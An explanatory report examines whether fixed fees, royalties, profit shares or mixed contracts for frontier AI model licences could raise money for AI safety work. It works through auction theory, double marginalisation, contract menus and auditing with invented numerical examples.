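# Funding AI safety work from licence fees and royalties on frontier models

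## Licences, payments and safety budgets

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train such models and sell the right to use them. They also put some of their money and computing power into safety work, meaning research, testing and oversight intended to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems. Sales could fund this work, but it is unclear whether customers should pay one sum at signing or a share of what they later earn from the model, and whether the money would reach the safety researchers.

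### Two meanings of "licence"

Under a commercial licence, the developer that owns a model (the licensor) sells a customer (the licensee) the right to use it.

Writers on AI policy often use "licence" to mean a permission that a government grants. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses "licensing the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI" as one way to make developers comply with safety standards. It also defines frontier AI more narrowly than everyday usage does, as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Under such a regime, a developer without a permit could not release its model, however much customers would pay for it. Governments can also charge for permits, by auction or levy, but the developer then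 pays the fee rather than receiving it. "Licence" without an adjective will mean the commercial permission to use a model.

### How a model reaches a customer

Most customers send text to the developer's servers and get an answer back, without receiving a copy of the model. They do this through an API, a connection by which one program calls another. The developer meters this traffic in tokens, the small pieces of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, while individual users can take a fixed monthly subscription instead. Metered access lets the seller see usage well and gives it some control over that usage. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that a laboratory can enforce restrictions on users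 and run safety filters through its API. But the bill depends on the number of tokens rather than the value of the result, so a failed project costs the same as one that produces a successful drug if each uses a million tokens.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their customers' existing cloud accounts. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. This channel brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Fees to such partners were $2.7 billion higher than in the first half of 2025. The developer also sees less of its customers, because the reseller holds their accounts. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies, which also compete with it, have "visibility into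 our pricing and commercial terms."

A developer can also hand over the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The licensee then runs the model on its own machines, where the licensor can't meter its use. Seger and colleagues examine the extreme case, free public release, in which anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards or train the model further without oversight, and nobody can recall the model or force users to install a fix. A paid private licence is less extreme because the licensor knows who holds the copy and can require reports and audits in the contract. The licensor still has to rely on those reports to learn how much the licensee used the model.

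There is no sharp line between these routes. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a matter of degree, from documentation and adaptation tools for a closed API to downloadable weights. A company that gives away a model's weights can still earn revenue from the model. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models, from which other people have built more than 150,000 published variants, and charges for hosting and running the same models in its own cloud.

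### Forms of payment

OpenAI has said it wants to go beyond subscriptions and metering. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that licensing, intellectual property agreements and outcome-based pricing "will share in the value created," and she names drug discovery as one of the fields. The Information reported that she suggested at Davos that OpenAI could take a licence to a drug discovered with its technology, in effect a stake in the profits. Kevin Weil of OpenAI later narrowed this to partnerships with large organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

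A hypothetical deal shows how the possible payments differ. A laboratory lets a drug company use its model to search for a heart drug. If the search succeeds, the company sells 20 million doses a year at $100 each. Its annual revenue is $2 billion, and the costs both sides have agreed to count are $1.4 billion. A rival drug might later force the price down to $80 a dose, with doses and costs unchanged.

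A *fixed fee* is set at signing and does not change with later results. The size of a *contingent payment* depends on something the parties observe after signing. Everything else on the list is a contingent payment or includes one. A *royalty* can be an amount per unit (a *unit royalty*) or a share of the licensee's revenue (a *revenue royalty*). A *profit share* is a share of revenue after agreed costs. A *milestone payment* is due when a stated event happens, such as a regulator's approval. With *equity*, the laboratory takes shares in the drug company. A *two-part contract* combines a fixed fee with a royalty.

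| Form | Terms in the invented deal | If the search fails | Each year at $100 a dose | Each year at $80 a dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | $50m at signing | Laboratory keeps $50m | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Unit royalty | $3 per dose | Nothing | $60m | $60m |
| Revenue royalty | 3% of sales | Nothing | $60m | $48m |
| Profit share | 10% of sales after agreed costs | Nothing | $60m | $20m |
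| Milestone payment | $100m on approval | Nothing | Nothing beyond the $100m | Nothing beyond the $100m |
| Equity | 2% of the company's shares | Depends on its other drugs | Depends on the whole company | Depends on the whole company |
| Two-part contract | $20m at signing, plus 2% of sales | Laboratory keeps $20m | $40m | $32m |

At $100 a dose, the two pure royalties and the profit share pay the same amount. After the price cut, the unit royalty stays the same, the revenue royalty falls by a fifth, as sales revenue does, and the profit share falls by two thirds. A profit share also makes the laboratory's income depend on costs that the drug company itself records.

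By these definitions, the ordinary price per token is already a unit royalty, charged on use of the model instead of on doses of the drug. Laboratories therefore collect contingent payments today, and some companies in the industry also share revenue, most prominently Microsoft and OpenAI. Friar proposes changing the *royalty base*, the revenue or usage on which a royalty is calculated. She writes that spending on OpenAI's API already grows "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered," but this overstates the link, because spending grows with the number of tokens whether or not they produce a useful outcome. Laboratories must also pay for the computing power to produce every token, a cost that drug royalties would not have. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, for training as well as for serving customers, against revenue of $16.3 billion.

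Pharmaceutical deals usually combine these forms of payment. In October 2026 AstraZeneca agreed to pay the biotechnology company insitro $40 million up front, up to about $1.46 billion in milestones and a single-digit percentage of future sales, according to Reuters' *AstraZeneca strikes $40 million AI drug discovery deal with Insitro*. Insitro does much of the discovery work itself, so it is more a research partner than a licensor of a general-purpose model. *AI Meets The Lab* (2026), a survey of such collaborations by the law firm Jones Day, places them on a spectrum from milestones and royalties to platform subscriptions, which charge for usage whether or not a treatment works.

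In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, Albergotti (2026) thinks drug companies would not give a general-purpose laboratory a royalty. He argues that free software is not worth a share of drug revenue, because clinical trials are the bottleneck and drug candidates found with AI are no more likely than others to win final approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him that the company was not making such deals now and might invest in some projects that need a great deal of capital. That would be a different arrangement, since OpenAI would earn its share partly by putting up money.

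### What the parties cannot see or control

Such contracts have two common economic problems. One is *private information*, which is something relevant to the contract that one party knows and the other does not. Suppose the laboratory has run its model on old drug programmes and knows how often the proposed molecules turned out to be toxic, but the drug company has seen only a demonstration. The company cannot tell a fair fee from an inflated one, so it may offer little for a very good model.

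*Moral hazard* arises after signing, when the result depends on a party's effort or conduct that the contract cannot specify. The drug company decides how many of its chemists will follow up the model's suggestions. A contract can demand "reasonable efforts," but an outsider would struggle to judge whether that required twelve chemists or only six. The more of the proceeds the company has promised to others, the less it gains from assigning the extra six. Xu and colleagues build their economic model around a similar decision. After the developer sets the licence fee, a deployer, the firm that turns an AI model into a product, chooses how much to spend on adapting it, and a higher fee can reduce that spending.

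### From revenue to safety money

How much safety work does a licence pay for? The answer is a product of four terms:

safety money = value created downstream × share paid to the licensor × share earmarked × share that is additional

*Value created downstream* is what licensees and their customers gain from the model compared with doing without it. An *earmark* is a binding rule that reserves part of a revenue stream for a stated purpose. Money is *additional* if nobody would have spent it on safety work anyway.

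Suppose a model creates $10 billion of value and licensees pay the developer 5 percent of that, or $500 million. An earmark reserves 10 percent of the payments, or $50 million, for safety work. If the developer would have spent half of that on safety anyway, the licences add $25 million to safety spending, or 0.25 percent of the value created.

This is an accounting identity, so it doesn't predict how licensees will behave, and a change in one term can change another. Doubling the share paid to 10 percent doubles the safety money only if licensees use the model as much as before. If they use it less and the value falls to $4 billion, the safety money comes to $20 million, which is less than at the lower rate. The share paid also differs from the royalty rate, because the royalty is charged on all sales, including those not due to the model. In the drug deal, a 3 percent royalty on $2 billion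 of sales brings in $60 million. If the model accounts for only $300 million of those sales, and the rest is due to chemists and trials, the laboratory collects 20 percent of the value its model created, and this is where Albergotti's objection is strongest.

The earmark is easy to overlook because some developers already have a public mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Directors can cite that duty when they fund safety work, but the duty does not reserve a percentage of anything, so it leaves the earmarked share in the identity at zero.

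Additionality may be the hardest term to verify. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. A company with that much money is probably not leaving safety projects undone for lack of another $50 million, and it could offset a new earmark by cutting what it had planned to spend on safety from general funds. An outsider would need to know the planned budget to rule this out, and there is little public evidence even on existing budgets. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing in one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an outside estimate based on what laboratories publish,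 shows safety's share of Anthropic's output falling, but notes that the company's product teams may simply have begun to publish more. Neither figure shows what Anthropic would have spent on safety without a given stream of licence revenue.

### Three questions, and who has studied them

The first two terms of the identity determine which contract raises the most money, and the last two determine how much of that money reaches safety work. A contract can therefore raise a lot of money and still fund little safety work. The identity does not measure whether risk falls as a result. The $25 million might pay for a decisive test or a redundant one, and the sales that produced it might have put a dangerous model into more hands.

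No study appears to compare royalties with fixed fees as a source of safety funding. Xu and colleagues study a developer that sets a licence fee and a deployer that responds, but they examine openness, competition and economic welfare, not safety budgets.

The closest work in safety research is Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which models one laboratory that starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research (work that makes models stronger), 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator wants more for safety and has to take it from one of the other two uses. If it comes from customers, every new capability still arrives on the same date. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge time to accumulate but prolongs exposure to existing models. It also delays the point at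 which capability research ends and its chips become free for customers.

Which source takes less service from customers therefore depends on how much of the computing power they can use after that day. With Gan's baseline numbers, customers should give up the computing power if that share is above 63.5 percent, and capability research should contribute as well if it is below. The answer also depends on the starting shares. According to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing expenditure went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, Gan finds that customers lose less service if capability research gives up the computing power, even if they could use every chip that the research frees.

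In the baseline, safety research funded by customers and concentrated early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Gan states that such numbers come from a scenario built on judgments about risk, so the drop is a result of the model, not a forecast. Customers fund the research in this model by receiving less service, not through fees or royalties.

Gan also collects earlier proposals. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. The first two proposals set a share for safety and take the size of the budget as given, while the chip tax would raise money without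 a licence contract.

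## Why a royalty can raise more than a fixed fee

A firm that wants to license a model usually knows better than the laboratory how much it will earn from the model. A drug company, for example, knows its own chemists, its pipeline and the prices it can charge, and it has no reason to tell the laboratory how much it could afford to pay. If the payment depends on revenue that both sides can observe later, a firm that understated its prospects still pays more when it does well. The firm therefore gains less from its private knowledge, and the laboratory receives that money instead.

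This argument has three premises: the buyer is better informed than the seller, later revenue is observable, and tying the payment to revenue narrows the buyer's advantage. Whether the first two hold depends on the market. Economists have proved versions of the third for auctions, where competing bids set the price.

### Two firms bid for one licence

Suppose a laboratory auctions an exclusive licence to a model, and two firms want it. Each would have to spend $20 million to deploy the model. Firm A would then earn $120 million in revenue and firm B $80 million, so the licence is worth $100 million to A and $60 million to B. The laboratory doesn't know what the licence is worth to either firm.

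It holds a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid. A firm's bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so each firm does best by bidding the most it could pay without making a loss. If the firms bid in cash, A bids 100 and B bids 60, so A wins, pays 60 and keeps a profit of 40.

Now suppose the laboratory announces beforehand that the winner will also owe half of its revenue. Both firms lower their cash bids. B would keep 40 of its 80 in revenue and spend 20 on deployment, so it bids 20. A bids 40, wins, and pays B's bid of 20 plus a royalty of 60, for a total of 80. The laboratory gains because the royalty brings in half of A's revenue but lowers the cash payment by only half of B's revenue, which is smaller.

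The firms could also bid royalty rates and no cash. B can afford to give up 75 percent of its revenue and A about 83 percent. A wins and pays B's rate, which on A's revenue of 120 comes to 90.

| Auction | B's best offer | A pays | A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Cash plus a preset 50% royalty | 20 in cash | 20 + 60 = 80 | 20 |
| Royalty rates | 75% of revenue | 90 | 10 |

A wins every time and creates the same profit of 100, so the laboratory's extra income comes entirely out of A's share. With a preset royalty rate *r*, B bids 80(1 − *r*) − 20 in cash, and A pays that plus 120*r*, a total of 60 + 40*r*. The 40 is the gap between the two firms' revenues. At a rate of 75 percent, B's cash bid falls to zero and the total reaches 90, the same as when the firms bid rates.

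If the royalty rate were above 75 percent, the laboratory would have to pay the winner to take the licence. At a rate close to 100 percent, it would hand over nearly 20 for deployment and collect nearly all of the 120, leaving A with almost nothing. The economist Jacques Crémer pointed out in 1987 that a seller could take the whole gain this way. But if the laboratory cannot check that the winner spends the 20 on deployment, any firm can bid, keep the money and do nothing.

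### The linkage principle

Hansen (1985), the first to study auctions of this kind, showed in *Auctions with contingent payments* that a second-price auction raises more on average when bidders offer shares of the proceeds instead of cash. John Riley found in 1988 that adding a royalty to the cash bid also increases the seller's expected revenue in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Bidding with Securities*, give the same intuition for both results. The winner's profit is the gap between its own valuation and the runner-up's, and a share of the proceeds shrinks that gap.

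The general idea is the *linkage principle*, which Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber used in 1982 to compare cash auctions. Suppose the price depends partly on a quantity that tends to be high when the bidder's private news is good. A bidder with good news then expects to pay more even if it bids as though the news were bad, so it profits less from hiding it. In a cash auction, that quantity can only be something like the rivals' bids, which are linked to the bidder's news only if the bidders' estimates are correlated. A royalty ties the price to the winner's own revenue, so it works even when firms' prospects are independent of one another.

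### Steeper payments

If a royalty raises more than cash because the payment rises with revenue, a payment that rises more sharply should raise even more. DeMarzo and colleagues prove this, assuming that every bidder must make the same initial investment and cares only about average profit, not risk. They also assume that a bidder's favourable private information makes high revenue more likely, in a fairly strict sense.

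To define "more sharply", they compare what a bidder with a given private estimate would expect to pay. One form of payment is *steeper* than another if its expected cost rises faster as the estimate improves from the point where both forms have the same expected cost. One family of payments is steeper than another if this holds for every pair made up of one payment from each. Comparing how payments rise with revenue doesn't work, because the ranking can change with the level of revenue. A debt, for instance, takes every dollar up to a limit and nothing beyond it, so it rises faster than a royalty at low revenue and more slowly at high revenue.

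The proof for a second-price auction is short. The runner-up bids terms on which it would just break even, so it would expect to pay its full valuation, whatever the form of payment. The winner gets the same terms, so it expects to pay the runner-up's valuation plus whatever extra those terms cost a better firm. Steeper terms make that extra larger. In the auction of royalty rates above, the runner-up's valuation is 60 and the extra is 30, which is 75 percent of the 40 by which A's revenue exceeds B's.

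DeMarzo and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with an example of two bidders for a risky project that needs an investment of 100. Each bidder's expected profit is between 20 and 110, with every value equally likely. The higher of the two expected profits averages 80, so no auction could raise more than that on average.

| What the firms bid | What the winner owes | Seller's expected revenue |
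|---|---|---|
| Cash | A fixed amount | 50.00 |
| Debt | All revenue up to a limit | 50.14 |
| Royalty rate | A share of all revenue | 58.65 |
| Call option | All revenue above a threshold | 74.49 |

In second-price auctions, the royalty captures about 29 percent of the 30 that a cash auction leaves with the winner, and the call option about 82 percent. Switching to a first-price auction changes none of these figures by more than 0.1, so the form of payment matters far more here than the auction rules.

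A profit share with a fixed deduction for costs takes nothing until revenue passes the deduction, then takes a larger part of the rest than a plain royalty would. This makes it steeper, so it raises more under the same assumptions. But the deduction can be too large. If the laboratory let A and B deduct the full 20, both could offer it nearly 100 percent of the profit, and it could no longer tell from their offers which firm was better.

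The laboratory also has to be able to insist on the form of payment. DeMarzo and colleagues examine what happens when a seller can't, and instead picks the best of whatever the bidders offer. Bidders who have cash then offer it, and the seller earns the least that any of the auctions would bring. In the invented auction, B's best royalty offer, 75 percent, is worth 60 to the laboratory. A can beat it with 61 in cash and keep 39, whereas the auction of royalty rates would have left it with 10. A strong firm prefers a fixed fee because a royalty would cost it more than it would cost a weaker rival. DeMarzo and colleagues think that most auction-like deals are of this informal kind, and a negotiated licence for a model would be too.

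Sogo, Bernhardt and Liu, in *Endogenous Entry To Security-Bid Auctions*, study auctions in which firms must pay a cost to take part. They find that when the seller holds the expected value of the minimum bid constant, steeper payments attract more bidders, which raises revenue further.

### When the wrong firm wins

The royalty's advantage over a fixed fee depends heavily on the assumption that every firm has the same deployment cost. Suppose firm C would earn 200 from the licence but must spend 100 to retrain staff and rebuild its systems, while firm D would earn 50 and spend only 10. The licence is worth 100 to C and 40 to D. In a cash auction, C wins and pays D's bid of 40. If the firms bid royalty rates instead, C can offer at most 50 percent and D can offer 80. D wins and pays C's rate of 50 percent on its revenue of 50, so the laboratory collects only 25. The licence also goes to the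 firm that would make a profit of 40 rather than the one that would make 100.

Che and Kim (2009) make this point in a comment on DeMarzo and colleagues' *Bidding with Securities*. A firm with profit *v* before any payment to the seller and investment *x* can offer a share of up to *v*/(*v* + *x*). The auction therefore picks the firm with the lowest investment per dollar of profit, which may not be the firm with the highest profit. Che and Kim prove that if investment rises faster than profit from one firm to the next, the ranking reverses, so cash or debt raises more than a royalty and a call option raises least. For C and D, the option would bring in nothing. Che and Kim consider it plausible that investment rises faster than profit, since a buyer willing to put more into an asset can often get more out of it.

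This is a serious problem for auctions of royalty rates, but in this example a moderate preset royalty still raises more than cash alone. If the laboratory fixes the rate at 20 percent and lets the firms bid cash on top, C bids 60 and D bids 30. C wins and pays 30 plus a royalty of 40, or 70 in all, compared with 40 from cash alone. The laboratory's income keeps rising as the preset rate approaches 40 percent. Above that rate D wins, and at 50 percent the laboratory receives only 25. So the laboratory can gain from a royalty even when costs differ, but it needs some idea of how much they differ, because too high a rate can raise less than charging no royalty.

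High royalty rates can also stop the winning bidder from using what it bought. DeMarzo and colleagues cite American oil leases on which companies had bid such high royalties that drilling was no longer worth the cost. The companies left the fields undeveloped, and the government received almost nothing. Even if the licensee keeps producing, a royalty per unit of use can reduce output by making each additional unit more expensive.

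### Who bears the risk

So far we have assumed that firms care only about their average return. Many would rather have a safe return than a risky one with the same average, which gives the laboratory a second reason to prefer a royalty.

Suppose a start-up has 100 in the bank. A licence would bring it 200 if its product works and nothing if it fails, with even chances, so the licence is worth 100 on average. Economists often represent caution by valuing wealth at its square root, which makes losing a dollar matter more than gaining one. A start-up with those preferences would pay a fixed fee of at most 75. (The fee would leave it with 225 or 25, whose square roots, 15 and 5, average 10, the square root of the 100 it has now.) Under a royalty of 90 percent, it would pay 180 on success and nothing on failure. It can't lose money, so it accepts, and the laboratory collects 90 on average. If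 the start-up had only 30 in the bank and nobody would lend to it, it could pay at most 30 up front, and the royalty would triple the laboratory's expected income.

In exchange, the laboratory takes on the risk of getting nothing. It can bear this more easily if it has large reserves or many licensees whose products don't all fail together. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, a section of an economics textbook, describes how the seller of the American television rights to the Seoul Olympics took on this kind of risk by accepting a payment that depended on the size of the audience.

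*Auctions with a Profit Sharing Contract* (Abhishek, Hajek and Williams, 2011) combines the information argument with buyers' caution about risk. In its model, each buyer has a private estimate of an asset's value, and one buyer's estimate may be informative about what the asset is worth to another. The winner pays a price set by auction and later gives the seller a fixed share of the profit that remains after that price. Buyers may be averse to risk, but the seller is not.

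They prove that the seller's expected total income is at least as high with a profit share as with a one-time payment, and that it never falls as the share grows. Buyers bid less at the auction, but the profit share makes up for it. If the seller also bears the same share of any loss, total income is higher still, because the winner is partly insured and bids no longer fall. Cautious buyers even raise their bids. In an example with two buyers and an asset that turns out to be worth either 1 or 0, a one-time payment raises 0.33 on average, while taking half of both profits and losses raises 0.44.

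These results treat the asset's value as given. Abhishek and colleagues let the winner add to it through effort that the seller can't observe. A larger share then gives the winner less reason to work, so the best share can be well below 100 percent. They prove that taking a small share of profits and losses still raises more than taking none. With no share, the winner works until a little more effort would bring almost no net gain. Introducing a small share reduces that effort slightly, which loses almost no value, while the gain from linkage begins at once. In one version of their example, the best share is a third, which raises about 5 percent more than a one-time payment, and any share above two thirds raises less than taking no share. Governments have taken very different shares, such as 3 to 8 percent in India's auction of 3G spectrum and 61 to 89 percent of production in Libya's 2005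 oil auction.

*On Bidding with Securities* (2011), by the same three economists, finds that the steepness ranking holds for cautious buyers in a second-price auction. The ranking fails if good news merely makes higher revenue more likely in the ordinary sense. For example, a firm might learn from an internal test that its product probably won't flop, but learn nothing about the chance of a blockbuster. If payment is due only on a blockbuster, a firm with good news expects to pay no more than a firm with bad news, so the payment is no longer linked to the private news. A plain royalty still depends on whether the product flops. The case for royalties over fixed fees is therefore more robust than the case for ever steeper payments, since Abhishek and colleagues' profit-sharing results need only a weaker link between the payment and the private news.

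### Selling to many customers at once

This reasoning is hard to apply to frontier models because laboratories rarely auction them. Unlike an oil field, a model can serve thousands of customers at once, and most pay a posted price, so there is no runner-up whose bid determines what the winner pays.

Part of the argument still applies. Suppose the laboratory sells non-exclusive licences to two firms, A and B, whose revenues of 120 and 80 don't depend on whether the other has a licence. With a single fixed fee, the laboratory can charge 60 and sell to both, raising 120 in total, or charge 100 and sell only to A. A royalty of 75 percent raises 90 from A and 60 from B, or 150 in total. With the royalty, the laboratory charges each firm roughly what the licence is worth to it without needing to know which firm is which.

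A fixed fee can also raise more than a royalty. Suppose one firm earns 200 from the model at a cost of 150, and another earns 60 at a cost of 10. The licence is worth 50 to each, so a fee of 50 raises 100. A royalty that both will accept can be no higher than 25 percent, which raises only 65. So for non-exclusive licences, the choice depends largely on whether customers differ more in what they earn from the model or in what they must spend to use it. These firms are invented, and a laboratory would need to find out which is true of its own customers.

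The premise about private information looks reasonable for a drug company or a bank. The laboratory also has private information about the model, which makes the price harder to set under any form of payment.

Observable revenue is a harder condition to meet. A drug has its own sales figures, but a bank that uses a model to write software or answer complaints has no separate revenue from it, and a share of the bank's total revenue would mostly measure other things. The ordinary price per token is a unit royalty on usage, which links the payment to revenue only loosely. Where separate revenue does exist but only the licensee sees it, the laboratory has to pay for audits. In *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification*, Ball and Pekkarinen (2024) solve for the auction that raises the most after auditing costs, with intellectual property licences as their example.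 The winner pays cash plus a royalty at a constant rate up to a cap, and a higher bidder pays more cash and has a lower cap. Costly audits therefore move the best contract part of the way back towards a fixed fee.

The argument assumes that the seller can insist on a royalty, and this is probably the premise that fits frontier models worst. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that are close substitutes for many purposes, so a customer with excellent prospects can go to whichever of them will take a fixed price. *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) reports an earlier result by Gorbenko and Malenko that competition pushes sellers towards flatter payments. If that result carries over to models, laboratories would find royalties hardest to obtain from the customers who would pay the most under them. Albergotti doubts that drug companies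 would ever agree to royalties, which fits this pattern, although his reason is the value of the product.

Wang and colleagues' own model gives a laboratory a counterargument. It covers assets whose value depends on work by both sides after the sale, such as AI algorithms that a university licenses and must keep improving. A seller that has already received a fixed fee has little reason to continue this work. When the seller's work is indispensable, the best contract in the model gives the seller more than half of the value created. This reasoning doesn't fit a general-purpose AI model well, since the laboratory would update it for everyone regardless of any single licence. It fits much better for a version built and maintained for one company's drug programme, and a laboratory could also auction an exclusive licence for such a version.

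Paying only on success helps a start-up with one product a great deal, but does little for a large pharmaceutical company, which can pay up front and spread its losses over many projects. *Shirking, Sharing Risk, and Shelving*, a study of university licences for early-stage inventions, offers some evidence that risk affects real contracts. It finds that risk sharing, moral hazard and private information all help to explain why milestone and annual payments are common. If the reason for a royalty is to share risk, laboratories should look for royalties mainly among young companies. These companies have small revenues and often fail, so a laboratory would need a large number of them before the income was steady enough to pay salaries.

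## When a fixed fee or a mixed contract raises more

The auction examples took each firm's revenue as given, so the form of payment affected only how that revenue was divided. But a firm that owes a royalty on every sale usually sells less, which leaves less money to divide. If the loss is large enough, the laboratory raises more with a fixed fee, or with a fee combined with a modest royalty.

### How a royalty cuts output

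Suppose a firm licenses a model to sell automated contract reviews. To sell *Q* thousand reviews a year, it must set the price at 100 − *Q* dollars, and each review costs $20 to deliver. To sell more, the firm must lower the price of every review, so an additional sale adds only 100 − 2*Q* dollars to revenue. The firm therefore expands until this equals its unit cost of $20, which happens at 40,000 reviews and a price of $60. Its annual profit is $40 × 40,000 = $1.6 million. A laboratory that knew all this could charge a fixed annual fee of $1.6 million, and the firm would still sell 40,000 reviews, because the fee is the same whatever it sells.

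A royalty of *r* dollars per review raises the firm's unit cost to 20 + *r* dollars. The firm then sells 40 − *r*/2 thousand reviews, and the laboratory collects *r*(40 − *r*/2) thousand dollars. The laboratory collects the most at a royalty of $40, when the firm sells 20 thousand reviews at $80 each. The laboratory gets $800,000 and the firm keeps $400,000. Together they get $400,000 less than the $1.6 million the firm would earn without a royalty, because the firm gives up sales that would have covered a cost of $20 but don't cover a cost of $60. Economists call this *double marginalisation* because the laboratory adds its margin to the cost and the firm then adds its own.

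A revenue royalty does less damage in this example. At 60 percent, the rate that raises the most, the firm keeps 40 cents of each dollar but pays the full $20 for each review, so it behaves as though a review cost $50. It sells 25 thousand reviews at $75 each, and the laboratory collects 1,125. If delivering a review cost nothing, a revenue royalty wouldn't change output, since the quantity that maximises revenue also maximises any fixed share of it. A profit share leaves output unchanged even when costs are positive. At 90 percent it would bring in 1,440 if the firm reported its costs honestly.

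The laboratory could also avoid the second margin by selling the reviews itself. Xu and colleagues find that merging the developer and deployer raises their joint profit when experience with a model makes that model much cheaper to adapt later. When experience reduces the cost only slightly, the merger can lower joint profit because it commits the deployer to the developer's model even if a rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

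Royalties on revenue also discourage investment. Suppose the firm could spend $10 million on adapting the model and earn $15 million more in revenue, with no other costs. With a fixed fee, it gains $5 million and goes ahead. With a 40 percent royalty, it keeps only $9 million of the new revenue, so it doesn't invest, and the laboratory loses the $6 million it would have collected. In general, at a royalty rate *s*, each dollar of investment has to bring in at least 1/(1 − *s*) dollars of revenue for the firm to break even. The loss is small at a rate of 3 percent but serious at the rates that looked attractive in the auction examples.

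### A choice of contracts

The laboratory could set the fee at 1,600 because it knew the demand. Suppose instead that demand is equally likely to be strong, with a price of 100 − *Q*, or weak, with a price of 80 − *Q*, and only the firm knows which. The licence is then worth 1,600 to the firm if demand is strong and 900 if it is weak. At a fee of 1,600, the firm buys only when demand is strong, so the laboratory raises 800 on average. The best single fee is 900, which the firm will pay in either case.

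| Contract | Strong firm pays | Weak firm pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Royalty of $35 per review | 787.5 | 437.5 | 612.5 |
| Fee of 625 plus $10 per review | 975 | 875 | 925 |
| Choice: fee of 1,100, or fee of 400 plus $20 per review | 1,100 | 800 | 950 |
| Fee of 200 plus 50% of revenue | 1,250 | 800 | 1,025 |

The second row shows the best pure unit royalty, and the third shows the best single combination of a fee and a unit royalty. The small royalty in the combination helps because a strong firm sells more reviews and so pays more in royalties.

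The fourth row is a *menu*, which lets the firm choose between two contracts. A weak firm can't afford the fee of 1,100, so it takes the lower fee with the royalty and just breaks even. A strong firm could take that contract too, but it would then sell 30 thousand reviews and owe 600 in royalties on top of the fee. That would leave it with 500, the same as if it paid the 1,100, so the laboratory could make it prefer the larger fee by taking a dollar off. The firm's choice therefore reveals its demand, because the royalty costs a firm with high sales more.

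The menu raises only 50 more than the flat fee, because the laboratory has to make the weak firm's contract worse in order to charge the strong firm more. The $20 royalty lets it collect 200 more from a strong firm, but cuts a weak firm's sales from 30 thousand to 20 thousand, so the laboratory collects 100 less from that firm. Since the two kinds of firm are equally likely, the average gain is half the difference. If they were more alike, there would be less hidden profit to recover. With weak demand at 90 − *Q*, for example, the gain falls to 12.5. If they differed much more, the laboratory would do better to charge a flat fee of 1,600, which only a strong firm would pay. With strong demand fixed at 100 − *Q* and both kinds equally likely, a menu of this kind never beats the better of the two flat fees by more than about 69.

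Combining a fixed fee with a revenue royalty, as in the last row, raises more than the menu, and no other combination of the two raises much more. A strong firm sells 50 percent more reviews than a weak one and charges more for each, so its revenue is 75 percent higher. This link between payment and the firm's strength also made royalties attractive in auctions. Used alone, a revenue royalty raises at most about 860, less than the flat fee. So the fee does most to protect output, and the royalty recovers some of the money the laboratory loses by not knowing the firm's strength, if it can observe the revenue.

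### Counting what the licensee owes

*Financial Terms in License Agreements* (Contreras 2020) calls the definition of "Net Sales", the usual royalty base, one of the most contentious parts of a licence. With a model, the dispute often begins with bundling. If a software company adds an AI assistant to a $30 office subscription, it may argue that the assistant accounts for $1 of the price, while the laboratory says $10. At a 5 percent royalty, the laboratory would receive either 5 cents or 50 cents per subscriber. A unit royalty avoids this argument, since discounts and losses don't affect it, but the parties still have to agree on what counts as a unit and who counts them. Contreras notes that licensors may prefer to charge for units made rather than units sold, because a production line is easier to monitor than scattered sales. Tokens are similarly easy to monitor because the API meters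 them.

Without such a meter, the laboratory needs audits, which work only if the licensee loses by cheating. Suppose a firm hides $1 million of royalties and the laboratory audits it one year in four. If the firm only has to repay what it hid, it loses nothing when caught and keeps $1 million when it isn't. The contract needs a penalty of at least $3 million on top of the repayment to remove the expected gain. If each audit costs $300,000, the laboratory spends an average of $75,000 a year auditing this licensee. That is worth paying for a large customer, but it is more than the whole royalty from a start-up that owes $50,000 a year. The laboratory may therefore find it least worthwhile to audit start-ups, which have the most to gain from a royalty because they pay only if they succeed.

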